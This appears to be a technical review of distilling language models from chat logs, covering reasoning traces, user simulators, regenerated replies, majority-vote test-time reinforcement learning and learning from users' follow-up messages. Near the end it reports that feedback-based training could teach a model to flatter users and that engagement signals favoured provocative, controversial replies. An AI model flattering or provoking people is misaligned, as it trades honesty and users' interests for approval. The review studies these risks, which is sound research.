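OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, compared two copies of one student model, one trained on a teacher's work with full reasoning traces and the other with the reasoning summaries that commercial users can see. The teacher was a model in OpenAI's Astra class, working on programming and defensive security tasks. Both students then had a light round of reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores, in per cent, as reported in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known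 weaknesses in software, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test.

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

In these runs, the students could use up to about 520,000 tokens. When the limit was only about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full traces. This is probably because full traces teach a student to reason at length, which lowers its score when it has to stop early. Griot and colleagues similarly found that students trained on full traces ran into the length limit on up to 15% of questions, while those trained on rewritten traces seldom did.

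OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that hidden reasoning deserves protection, and it used only one student model for the comparison. The company plans to repeat the comparison with other students and training methods. The advantage of full traces remained after reinforcement learning, though it grew on one test and shrank on the other.

However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that approximate traces can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces when reinforcement learning follows distillation. The teacher's exact words may not be the best training text. In *TraceForge* (2026), replacing the teacher's traces with ones in a style familiar to the student raised scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points, with the questions and answers unchanged.

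Together, these studies give good evidence that a student learns more when the training text includes substantial reasoning. The evidence that the reasoning must match the teacher's exactly is much weaker and comes mainly from one company's security tests.

### When a student learns little

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. Mixing long traces with short ones, or a large teacher's traces with a smaller teacher's, worked better than either alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which small models got much worse after training on even a small amount of long-trace data.

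The smallest student in *Compress-Distill* seems to contradict this, because it did best when trained on full traces despite having only 0.8 billion parameters. The number of traces may explain the difference. A small model may get enough practice from 283,000 traces to finish a long argument, but may learn only how to start one from a few thousand. Under LoRA, this student also gained less from full traces than any other student did, which fits the general pattern.

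The best account of the mismatch comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Working mainly at Apple, they trained teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the loss the student ends up with:

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

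L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher on ordinary text, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on D tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results.

The first term in the formula is the teacher's own loss. The rest is the student's shortfall, which gets smaller as the student grows or trains on more text, and larger as the teacher improves. For example, three teachers might have losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1, and the student might fall short of them by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45. The student's losses would then be 2.60, 2.50 and 2.55, so the middle teacher would be the best choice. Busbridge and colleagues observed in their experiments that a better teacher can produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.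 They also found that a teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students.

The formula applies to the example log only by analogy. These students were learning language from scratch by matching the teacher's full probabilities on web text, whereas the holder of a log has a trained base model and a set of replies. The reversal is still a good reason to try a weaker teacher, or shorter replies, before concluding that a small student can't learn a task.

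A student can also fail because the prompts were too narrow. In the ChatGPT study, training on 6,000 factual questions closed about two-thirds of the gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT on such questions, while training on a much larger mixture of conversations closed none of it. A developer who needs one skill should therefore collect prompts that exercise it, and shouldn't expect much improvement on other kinds of prompts. Before training, whoever holds the example log should count how many of its 10,000 conversations involve the task the student is meant to do.

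The loss also rewards a student for reproducing wrong replies. If 5% of the replies in the example log contain an error, the student trains on 500 wrong replies, all in the same confident tone as the correct ones. Even correct replies can do harm. Gudibande and colleagues warn that a student trained on facts its base model never learned may learn to produce plausible facts in general. Training on "Canberra" is safe for a model that already links the city with Australia. An obscure date from a much stronger teacher mostly teaches the student to answer questions about dates with a precise number, whether or not it has learned the right one.

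### Whether sampled text is too inefficient to matter

Some people doubt that a log threatens the company that owns the teacher, because copying a whole model from single sampled replies would take impractically many conversations. The cat-name example seems to support them.

That example is close to the worst case, though. After "The capital of Australia is", a good teacher may put 99% of its probability on "Canberra", and a single reply then reveals nearly all of the distribution. Reasoning traces contain many such tokens, since most of a calculation follows from the lines before it. The student also doesn't need a precise estimate at every position, because the method it has to learn recurs in thousands of traces and its base model already contains much of what that method requires.

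In experiments, DeepSeek's students and those in *Compress-Distill* learned from sampled text alone. Having the teacher's full probabilities does not guarantee success. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), one student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and others to match only the top-ranked tokens. All of them scored lower on reasoning tests than the model they started from. The paper's explanation is that the training text pulled the students away from what they could already do, so choosing suitable text can matter more than having the probabilities.

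The objection holds for copying a teacher's general knowledge, which Gudibande and colleagues thought would take a dataset close to the scale of pretraining. Later work on traces doesn't contradict them, because its gains are mostly in mathematics, science and code. A few hundred thousand well-chosen traces can transfer a valuable part of a commercial model's ability, though a log of 10,000 conversations isn't enough to reproduce the model.

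### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues expected a student that only imitates its teacher to be roughly limited by the teacher's ability. Some students in the scaling-law experiments still ended with a slightly lower loss than their teachers. The formula doesn't allow this, because its shortfall is never negative, but it is only accurate to within about 1%, so small exceptions are possible.

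Filtering is a more dependable way past the limit. Suppose a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. If it makes four independent attempts at each, it will solve about 97% of the problems at least once, and a verifier can discard the wrong attempts. The student then trains on correct solutions to nearly the whole set, which is better than the teacher does in a single attempt. Whether the student can do as well on new problems depends on its own capacity, and a small one may still fall short.

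During reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, so the teacher's ability no longer limits it. In OpenAI's experiment, the score of the student trained on summaries rose from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro during reinforcement learning, so most of its final score came after distillation. This makes it hard to say how much of a finished model's ability came from its teacher.

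The holder of the example log can use these methods only in part. Because the log has one reply per prompt, a verifier can discard a failed reply but can't replace it with another attempt. If the holder added reinforcement learning, the student could surpass the commercial model on a task with checkable answers, but it will probably remain a weaker imitation on open-ended requests.

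## Training on the user's side alone

The holder of the example log could also reverse ordinary fine-tuning and train a model only on what the users typed. The model would learn to write like a user, including how people phrase requests, which topics they raise, when they object and when they stop. It wouldn't learn the commercial model's answers, because no token of those answers is a training target.

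The developer can keep the replies as context but compute no loss on them, or delete them before training. In the example log, the choice doesn't affect how the model learns to write prompts, because each conversation has only one prompt and the model predicts it before seeing the reply. Either way, the targets are the same 600,000 tokens, one-sixth of the log.

Whether the service's replies are kept in context does matter when users write follow-ups. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the service replies "Sydney", and the user writes "Isn't it Canberra?" Keeping the reply in context lets the student learn that people object to wrong answers, whereas removing it leaves an objection without the answer it refers to.

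This follow-up also contains a fact, and since the user typed "Canberra", the student trains on it. Corrections and pasted documents can therefore teach a student facts. But most people ask a question because they don't know the answer, so their prompts seldom contain it.

### Whether prompts alone can improve answers

Training on prompts alone can change a model's answers. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took models that could already answer questions and trained them to predict the wording of new questions, without any answers. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.127 to 0.237 on medical questions and from 0.083 to 0.132 on agricultural ones. These scores measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so part of the gain may come from style or length. On school maths problems, scored only on whether the answer is correct,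 Llama-3-8B improved from 76.1% to 80.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 83.8% to 84.2%.

Their explanation uses an approximation for one small training step:

log P′(y | x) ≈ log P(y | x) + η × (gₓ · g_y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the right answer, P and P′ are the model's probabilities before and after the step, and η is the step size. The gradients gₓ and g_y are the directions the parameters would move to make the prompt and the answer more probable. If the two directions broadly agree, their product is positive, and learning to predict the prompt also makes the right answer more likely. Hu and colleagues found a positive product in 98.75% of the batches of specialist questions they checked.

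*Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (Xu, Chen and Yin, 2026) explains how training on the user's side alone can also make a model's answers worse. The probability of an answer given a prompt is the joint probability of the two divided by the probability of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has a probability of 0.010, and the prompt followed by the right answer has a probability of 0.004, so the model gives that answer 40% of the time. Training then doubles the prompt's probability to 0.020. If the joint probability rises to 0.010, the model will answer correctly 50% of the time, but if it rises only to 0.006, the model will answer correctly 30% of the time.

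Xu and colleagues studied models that take a few training steps on a single prompt before answering it. They warn that this can fit the model to the prompt's peculiarities and make the answer worse. They control this with a small network that adjusts the size of each step, but training that network required correct answers. Training on prompts alone seems most useful for getting a capable model used to the language of a specialist field. Any improvement draws on what the model already knew, since the training doesn't use the teacher's replies.

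### User language models

Developers can use the prompt side more directly by training a model to write user messages. Such a model, called a user language model, can serve as a user simulator, which converses with an assistant to test or train it. The common alternative is to prompt an ordinary chatbot to play a user.

Kong, Fan and colleagues made an early attempt in *PlatoLM* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 ShareGPT conversations, using ChatGPT's replies as context and computing the loss only on the users' questions. The resulting user simulator, Socratic, held new conversations with ChatGPT, and they trained an assistant on ChatGPT's side of them. For comparison, they also had ChatGPT play the user, starting from the same ShareGPT exchanges as Socratic. The assistant trained on Socratic's conversations scored 5.65 out of 10 on a two-turn benchmark, while the one trained with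 ChatGPT as the user scored 5.32.

Kong and colleagues ended each conversation when it reached 2,048 tokens, rather than training Socratic to end it. Many ShareGPT conversations end after one or two exchanges, so a model trained with an end marker would often have stopped there too.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did teach their model to stop. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and turned each conversation with K user messages into K + 1 training samples. For a conversation with two user messages, the samples are:

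| Context | Target |
|---|---|
| Intent | First message |
| Intent, first message and its reply | Second message |
| Intent, both messages and both replies | End-of-conversation marker |

The intent is a short description of what the user wanted, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. Without one, a developer can't direct the simulator to a particular task. But if an intent contains every detail, the simulator just repeats it, so the intents gave only the general goal.

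This produced 1,047,930 samples from 343,951 conversations. The example log would produce 20,000 samples, and in half of them the target would be the end marker that follows the first reply. A model trained on them would learn to end every conversation after the first reply.

The larger of the two resulting models, UserLM-8b, started from a base version of Llama 3. The table compares it with GPT-4o prompted to play a user.

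| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Average "human-written" score from an AI detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Ending conversations when the real user did (F1) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71% | 95% | – |

F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed endings and premature ones. In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. In the user's role, GPT-4o usually gave one but UserLM-8b seldom did, so training on users' messages had taught UserLM-8b to behave like someone seeking an answer.

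Naous and colleagues then had both simulators bring 65 maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant's average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score a more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8b probably caused some of the failures itself, because it conveyed only about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in them.

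Later work supports this suspicion. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a simulated conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, passed basic quality checks, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. Only 13.0% of UserLM-8b's conversations were valid, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model prompted to play a user. Real conversations passed 80.2% of the time.

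Their own model, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2%. They fine-tuned it on user messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the task and for fooling a detector that they kept retraining. Even so, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid when a task had seven parts. Training on logs makes a simulator sound much more like a user, but the simulator still can't reliably explain a complicated request.

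It also creates a privacy risk, because the developer can't mask the prompts. Gul and colleagues warn that such a model may reproduce private information from its training data.

### When users object

Users complain in a minority of their follow-up messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 follow-up messages in WildChat. The model classed 14.15% as criticism, 1.26% as praise and the other 84.59% as neutral, such as a new question or a change of topic. A user who sends a neutral message may still be dissatisfied, since people often respond to a poor answer by rewording the request.

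Training on the messages helped small models predict when a real user would object. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had an F1 score of 57 when prompted to play a user and 72 after fine-tuning. The 27-billion-parameter version went from 72 to 74, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 79 with prompting alone. A large model can therefore predict objections without this training, though the fine-tuned Gemma models matched the language of real users more closely.

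### Whether simulated users produce better assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this realism helps the people who use an assistant. They made two user simulators from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one by prompting it to play a user and the other by fine-tuning it on the user messages in WildChat. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, varying only the simulator each copy talked to. Two other language models scored the conversations, and the assistants were trained to get higher scores.

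The researchers then asked 283 people to do a writing task. Each person worked with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
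| Trained with prompted simulator vs. original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Practicing with the prompted simulator did not measurably improve the assistant. This part of the study used only the simplest prompting method, but Suh and colleagues tried better ones on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The best methods gave the simulator a real opening message or a personality such as "impatient". The assistant trained with personalities beat the original assistant 61.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate to 75.0%, while increasing the size of the prompted simulators produced no significant gain.

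The advantage over the simplest prompted simulator was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, and there was no significant difference in maths and coding. This is consistent with user messages showing an assistant how people behave but not how to solve their problems. The assistant was trained to give good replies using scores from other models, so the user's side improved it only in combination with those scores.

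### Which users the model imitates

A user language model imitates the people in its training log, who may differ from other users. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) compared seven collections of conversations, including WildChat, ShareGPT and ShareChat. They removed telltale markers and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a conversation came from without seeing the replies. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. When they selected conversations from three pairs of collections to have the same mix of topics, tasks and lengths, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

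Suh and Chang trained a user model on each collection, and the differences carried over to the models. They gave pairs of models the same intents and the same assistant. A classifier could tell which model in a pair had produced a conversation 62.9% to 91.5% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each user model also brought 100 school maths problems to two assistants, with five conversations per problem. The table shows how often the assistants succeeded with three of the user models.

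| User model's training data | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| ShareGPT | 24.8% | 14.4% |
| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% |

Success was low throughout, probably because the rules limited each user message to 25 words and stopped the simulator from copying out the problem. Qwen's success rate still varied by a factor of 2.8, and whether it looked better than Llama depended on the simulated users. Developers who use such a model to compare assistants should therefore repeat the test with user models trained on other logs.

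### Recovering the deleted replies

A user's follow-up messages reveal something about the model's replies even when the replies have been deleted. "That function still crashes" shows that the reply contained code that didn't work, though not what the code was. Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, call the general task the one-sided conversation problem. They hid one speaker's turns in four collections of conversations between people and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write the missing turns one at a time, with a row of x's for any detail it couldn't infer. GPT-4o then scored each result from 1 to 5 against the real turn.

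The first column of scores in the table is for reconstructions based only on what the visible speaker had said so far. For the other columns, Claude also had the visible speaker's next turn and the length of the missing turn.

| Conversations | Same meaning, earlier turns only | Same meaning, with next turn and length | Same purpose, with next turn and length | Avoids invented details, with next turn and length |
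|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written everyday dialogues | 1.85 | 2.63 | 3.60 | 4.77 |
| Written bookings and enquiries | 2.50 | 2.96 | 4.06 | 4.74 |
| Spoken bookings and enquiries | 1.67 | 2.29 | 2.96 | 3.22 |
| Unscripted video calls | 1.19 | 1.61 | 2.06 | 3.79 |

Claude recovered the purpose of a hidden turn better than its content. In one written booking conversation, the visible speaker wanted an expensive British restaurant. The hidden speaker had offered the Grafton Hotel Restaurant and asked for a time. Claude's version also offered a restaurant and asked for a time, but left the name blank. When Claude also had the turn lengths, it supplied the correct name, which appeared nowhere in the visible text. Claude had probably seen this public dataset in training, a possibility Ebert and colleagues acknowledge. It would not have that advantage with a private log.

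When only the earlier turns were available, removing the instruction to leave blanks lowered the score for avoiding invented details in written bookings from 4.71 to 3.14. Readers can't be relied on to notice these inventions. When people compared 25 of Claude's turns from the written bookings with the real ones, most judges preferred Claude's version in 56% of cases and the real one in 12%.

Errors in reconstructed turns can also spread to anything based on them. In another dialogue, the visible speaker asked "Did he hurt you?" and offered a lift. The hidden speaker had been robbed but not hurt, and wanted to go to the police. A summary based on Claude's reconstruction described a physical attack, threats and a trip to hospital. A summary of the visible side alone missed the robbery but correctly described someone offering help after a troubling event. GPT-4o generally ranked summaries made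 without reconstruction higher, except on the full video calls, which were at least ten times as long as the other conversations.

Replies from a commercial model would probably be harder to recover than these turns, most of which were short. A one-line follow-up can reveal little about most of a reply that runs to hundreds of tokens. The example log has no follow-ups, so a model asked to restore the missing replies would have only the prompts and would be answering the questions itself.

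## Using the prompts and discarding the replies

A developer can use the prompts without training the student to imitate the original replies, as long as something else shows what a good answer would be. This can be another model's answer, a check on the student's own attempts, or the user's next message.

### New answers from another model

The simplest method is to delete the commercial model's replies, send every prompt to an open-weight model whose licence permits training on its replies, and fine-tune the student on the new replies. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, suggested selecting good prompts from it and regenerating the answers. In the paper's experiments, a student trained on logged replies from open models, chosen by user votes, was much weaker than one trained on replies from proprietary models.

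Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) carried out the suggestion in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They wanted better answers and a permissive licence, so they discarded the original replies, which came from 25 models, some of them proprietary. They removed toxic conversations, kept the first user message of each remaining one, and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 prompts. Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-405B and Gemma-2-27B, each answered the whole set. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B scored on MT-Bench after fine-tuning on different replies. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 marks 80 multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

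| Replies to the users' prompts | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Original, picked at random where there were several | 4.10 |
| Original, best one where there were several | 4.15 |
| New, from Gemma-2-27B | 6.40 |
| New, from Llama-3.1-405B | 6.82 |

The original replies were from mid-2023, about a year before the new teacher models came out, so the comparison is good evidence that replies go out of date faster than prompts. It is not good evidence that open-weight models answer better than commercial ones. If the example log came from one of today's strongest models, regenerating its replies could make them worse.

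Ma and colleagues also found that prompts from real people gave better results than Magpie, a collection in which a model wrote both the prompts and the replies. With Llama-3.1-405B as the teacher and 49,052 examples in each set, the users' prompts led to a score of 6.20, compared with 5.61 for Magpie. Part of this advantage may come from selection, since Ma and colleagues used the highest-rated examples from their much larger set.

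The student's performance depends heavily on the teacher, the model that writes the new replies. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open-weight models answer the prompts in WildChat, because university researchers lacked a large public dataset for comparing teachers. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from one teacher at a time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the student scored 41.0% when trained on replies from Qwen2.5-72B, 24.9% with Llama-3.3-70B, and 13.4% with the 104-billion-parameter Command R+. No teacher was best on all nine benchmarks. The benefit of adding more data tapered off sooner with WildChat's original ChatGPT replies than with replies from three of the newer teachers.

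A teacher's own scores are a poor guide to how well its student will perform. Feuer and Hegde compared two teachers on six benchmarks, and the better teacher produced the better student on only half of them, no more often than chance. The students copied their teachers' formatting closely, much as students in the 2023 study had copied ChatGPT's style. A developer should therefore try several teachers on a sample of the prompts before regenerating replies for the whole log.

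Longer conversations are harder to regenerate because the user's later messages respond to the old replies. A user who writes "That function still crashes" is referring to code in the old reply, but the new reply may contain a different function that works. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only first messages, but their student models were then weaker on the second turn of MT-Bench than on the first.

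New replies also bring the new teacher's mistakes, and keeping the old teacher's text out takes care. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, allowed proprietary models such as Claude and GPT to write the user side of training conversations, but only open-weight models to write the replies. An audit of one version's fine-tuning data still found two places where text from the proprietary models had got in.

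### Attempts by the student itself

The student can also answer the prompts itself, if there is a way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Users' prompts seldom come with an answer key for a verifier to use. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a vote. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, the student makes 64 attempts at each question, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common answer becomes the label. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the attempts then makes the rewarded ones more likely.

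This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another set of math problems. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, so these figures measure how well it adapted to questions it had already seen. But training on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, and on MATH-500 the vote worked almost as well as the true answers.

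Suppose the correct answer to a question is 40 and the student makes eight attempts.

| Situation | The eight answers | Label from the vote | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 36, 36, 48 | 40 | 8 of 8 |
| Scattered errors | 36, 36, 40, 12, 48, 60, 72, 90 | 36 | 5 of 8 |
| Shared error | 36, 36, 36, 36, 36, 40, 40, 48 | 36 | 1 of 8 |

When errors are scattered, the label is wrong, but five wrong answers still correctly receive a reward of zero because they don't match it. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit" and use it to explain the improvement on AIME. At the start of training on AIME, the vote produced the right label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

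That second figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Zuo and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With a correct majority, each 40 gets +0.77 and each wrong answer −1.29. With scattered errors, each 36 gets +1.73 and everything else −0.58, including the one correct answer. Training then encourages only the wrong answer, 36, and does so more strongly because so few attempts agreed on it. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) observed this in real training runs, where weak majorities produced unreliable labels and strongly amplified wrong updates. Strong majorities produced reliable labels but taught the model little. For example, if all eight attempts agree, every adjusted reward is zero.

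A shared error is worse, because training makes the wrong answer, 36, more common and the next vote more lopsided. Taking more samples doesn't correct it, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a vote of nine attempts is right 73% of the time and a vote of 65 about 95%. If the chance is 40%, those figures fall to 27% and about 5%. Wang and colleagues add that a confidently wrong majority generally can't be distinguished from a right one without outside information.

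Several methods published in 2026 try to improve the vote. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) gives more weight to attempts with similar reasoning and high model confidence. This raised scores by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 20.4 for a plain vote. The difference is small, probably because all the evidence still comes from the student.

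The most promising successor, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from outside the vote. A second model turns each attempt into a short Python program, which an interpreter runs. If the program's result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt counts as several votes, and five worked best in the paper's tests. In the shared-error case, if both attempts that reached 40 pass the check and no others do, 40 has ten votes against five for 36, and the label and all eight rewards are correct. But if two of the attempts that reached 36 also pass, 36 wins by thirteen votes to ten.

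This method beat the plain vote in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks. On AIME, the plain vote raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 7.7% to 15.8%, while the checks raised it to 20.8%. The gain was largest on logic puzzles, where voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking the attempts with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

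The checks don't have to be very accurate. The model that wrote most of the programs had only 1.5 billion parameters, and it judged about 73% of one student's attempts correctly. With a checker of 0.5 billion parameters, though, the labels were less stable than under a plain vote. A developer who can label some similar questions can instead use them to train a model that corrects the vote's rewards. *TRUER* (2026) did this with a limited set of labelled problems, and did better than the plain vote in every configuration it tested.

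Training on the vote for longer can undo the gains. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every method whose rewards came from the model itself. Such training strengthens the preferences a model already has, so it helps only while the answers the model is confident in tend to be right. How soon the decline began depended mainly on the starting model. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

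Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Eight students may agree that a sum comes to 40, but eight good rewordings of an email will all be different. Most ordinary chatbot requests are like the email, so voting works on only part of a typical log.

### What the user wrote next

Developers were learning from users' follow-up messages before modern chatbots. In *Improved Goal Oriented Dialogue via Utterance Generation and Look Ahead*, Ben-David, Carmeli and Anaby-Tavor (2021) found that a customer-service model recognised requests better when it also learned to predict the customer's next message.

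Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-ups to train an assistant. Their method needs the old reply, but the student doesn't simply imitate it. The student first calculates the probability of each token in the logged reply, given the conversation up to that point. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. Each token's score is the difference:

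Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the i-th token of the reply, and o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely when the model is not shown the hint.

Suppose a service answers "The capital is Sydney" and the user writes "Isn't it Canberra?" The student might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 without the user's reply as a hint and 0.02 with it, a score of −2.71. The probabilities of the words "The capital is" would barely change, so those words would score near zero. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, training on these scores therefore discourages the mistake with little effect on the rest of the sentence.

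Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a subset of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up, and the other 14,000 contained around 50,000 replies with a user's reaction. The table shows results for two student models, with scores as percentages. The ArenaHard column covers the benchmark's maths and coding questions.

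| Student and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with follow-ups | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the logged replies | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with follow-ups | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with follow-ups from random WildChat conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

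Fine-tuning on the logged replies halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score. Some of those replies came from GPT-3.5, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Training on the same log improved Qwen3-4B when the users' follow-up messages determined which parts of the replies to encourage. This is the clearest case against imitating old replies, at least when the model being trained is already better than the one that wrote them.

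The improvements are mostly modest. The 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval is an exception, but Kleine Buening and colleagues had tuned the learning rate on that student, so the 2.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B is a safer guide. Two other students, from the OLMo family, gained 0.9 to 1.4 points on the same test.

Random conversations helped less, as expected if only about 15% of WildChat's follow-ups contain criticism or praise. Unrelated follow-ups seem to do little damage. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of two numbers, the scores for the email were close to zero.

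The method fails when users give no reaction or a misleading one. Someone who gets a bad answer may just close the page, leaving the same log as a satisfied user. A user who wrongly insists on "Sydney" could lead the student away from "Canberra". *WildReward* (2026), which trained a model to predict how WildChat users would receive a reply, found that users sometimes responded negatively to justified refusals, so it had to check refusals separately.

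Flattery is a related danger. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' test with simulated users, the student adapted quickly. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time. These users wanted short, casual answers, but the method could presumably teach a student just as quickly to flatter users who like flattery. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't tell harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

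*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), an earlier study of a deployed chatbot, used simpler signals of users' reactions, such as whether they replied at all, and found that the choice of signal mattered a great deal. One signal that favoured longer conversations gave a 12-point lead over the baseline in human ratings. But such signals also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, and rewarding any reply produced the most controversial ones, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking. A signal that combined length with signs of joy gave a 9.5-point lead and cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses what the user wrote instead of counting replies, which should reward provocation less, but users can still be pleased with a wrong answer.

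### Costs for the example log

Regenerating the example log's replies would take little computing time. Feuer and Hegde's slowest model, Qwen2.5-72B, processed 3,163 tokens per second on a machine with up to eight GPUs. At about that speed, it could read the 10,000 prompts and write 3 million tokens of new replies in less than an hour.

The student's own attempts would use far more tokens. Suppose 1,000 of the prompts have short answers that a program can compare. With 64 attempts per prompt and 1,000 tokens per attempt, one pass would take 64 million tokens. Ten passes, the number Zuo and colleagues used for MATH-500, would take 640 million, over 200 times as many as regenerating every reply. Checking the attempts can reduce the total. In Liao and colleagues' AIME runs, 16 checked attempts gave better results than 64 unchecked ones and used 60% fewer tokens.

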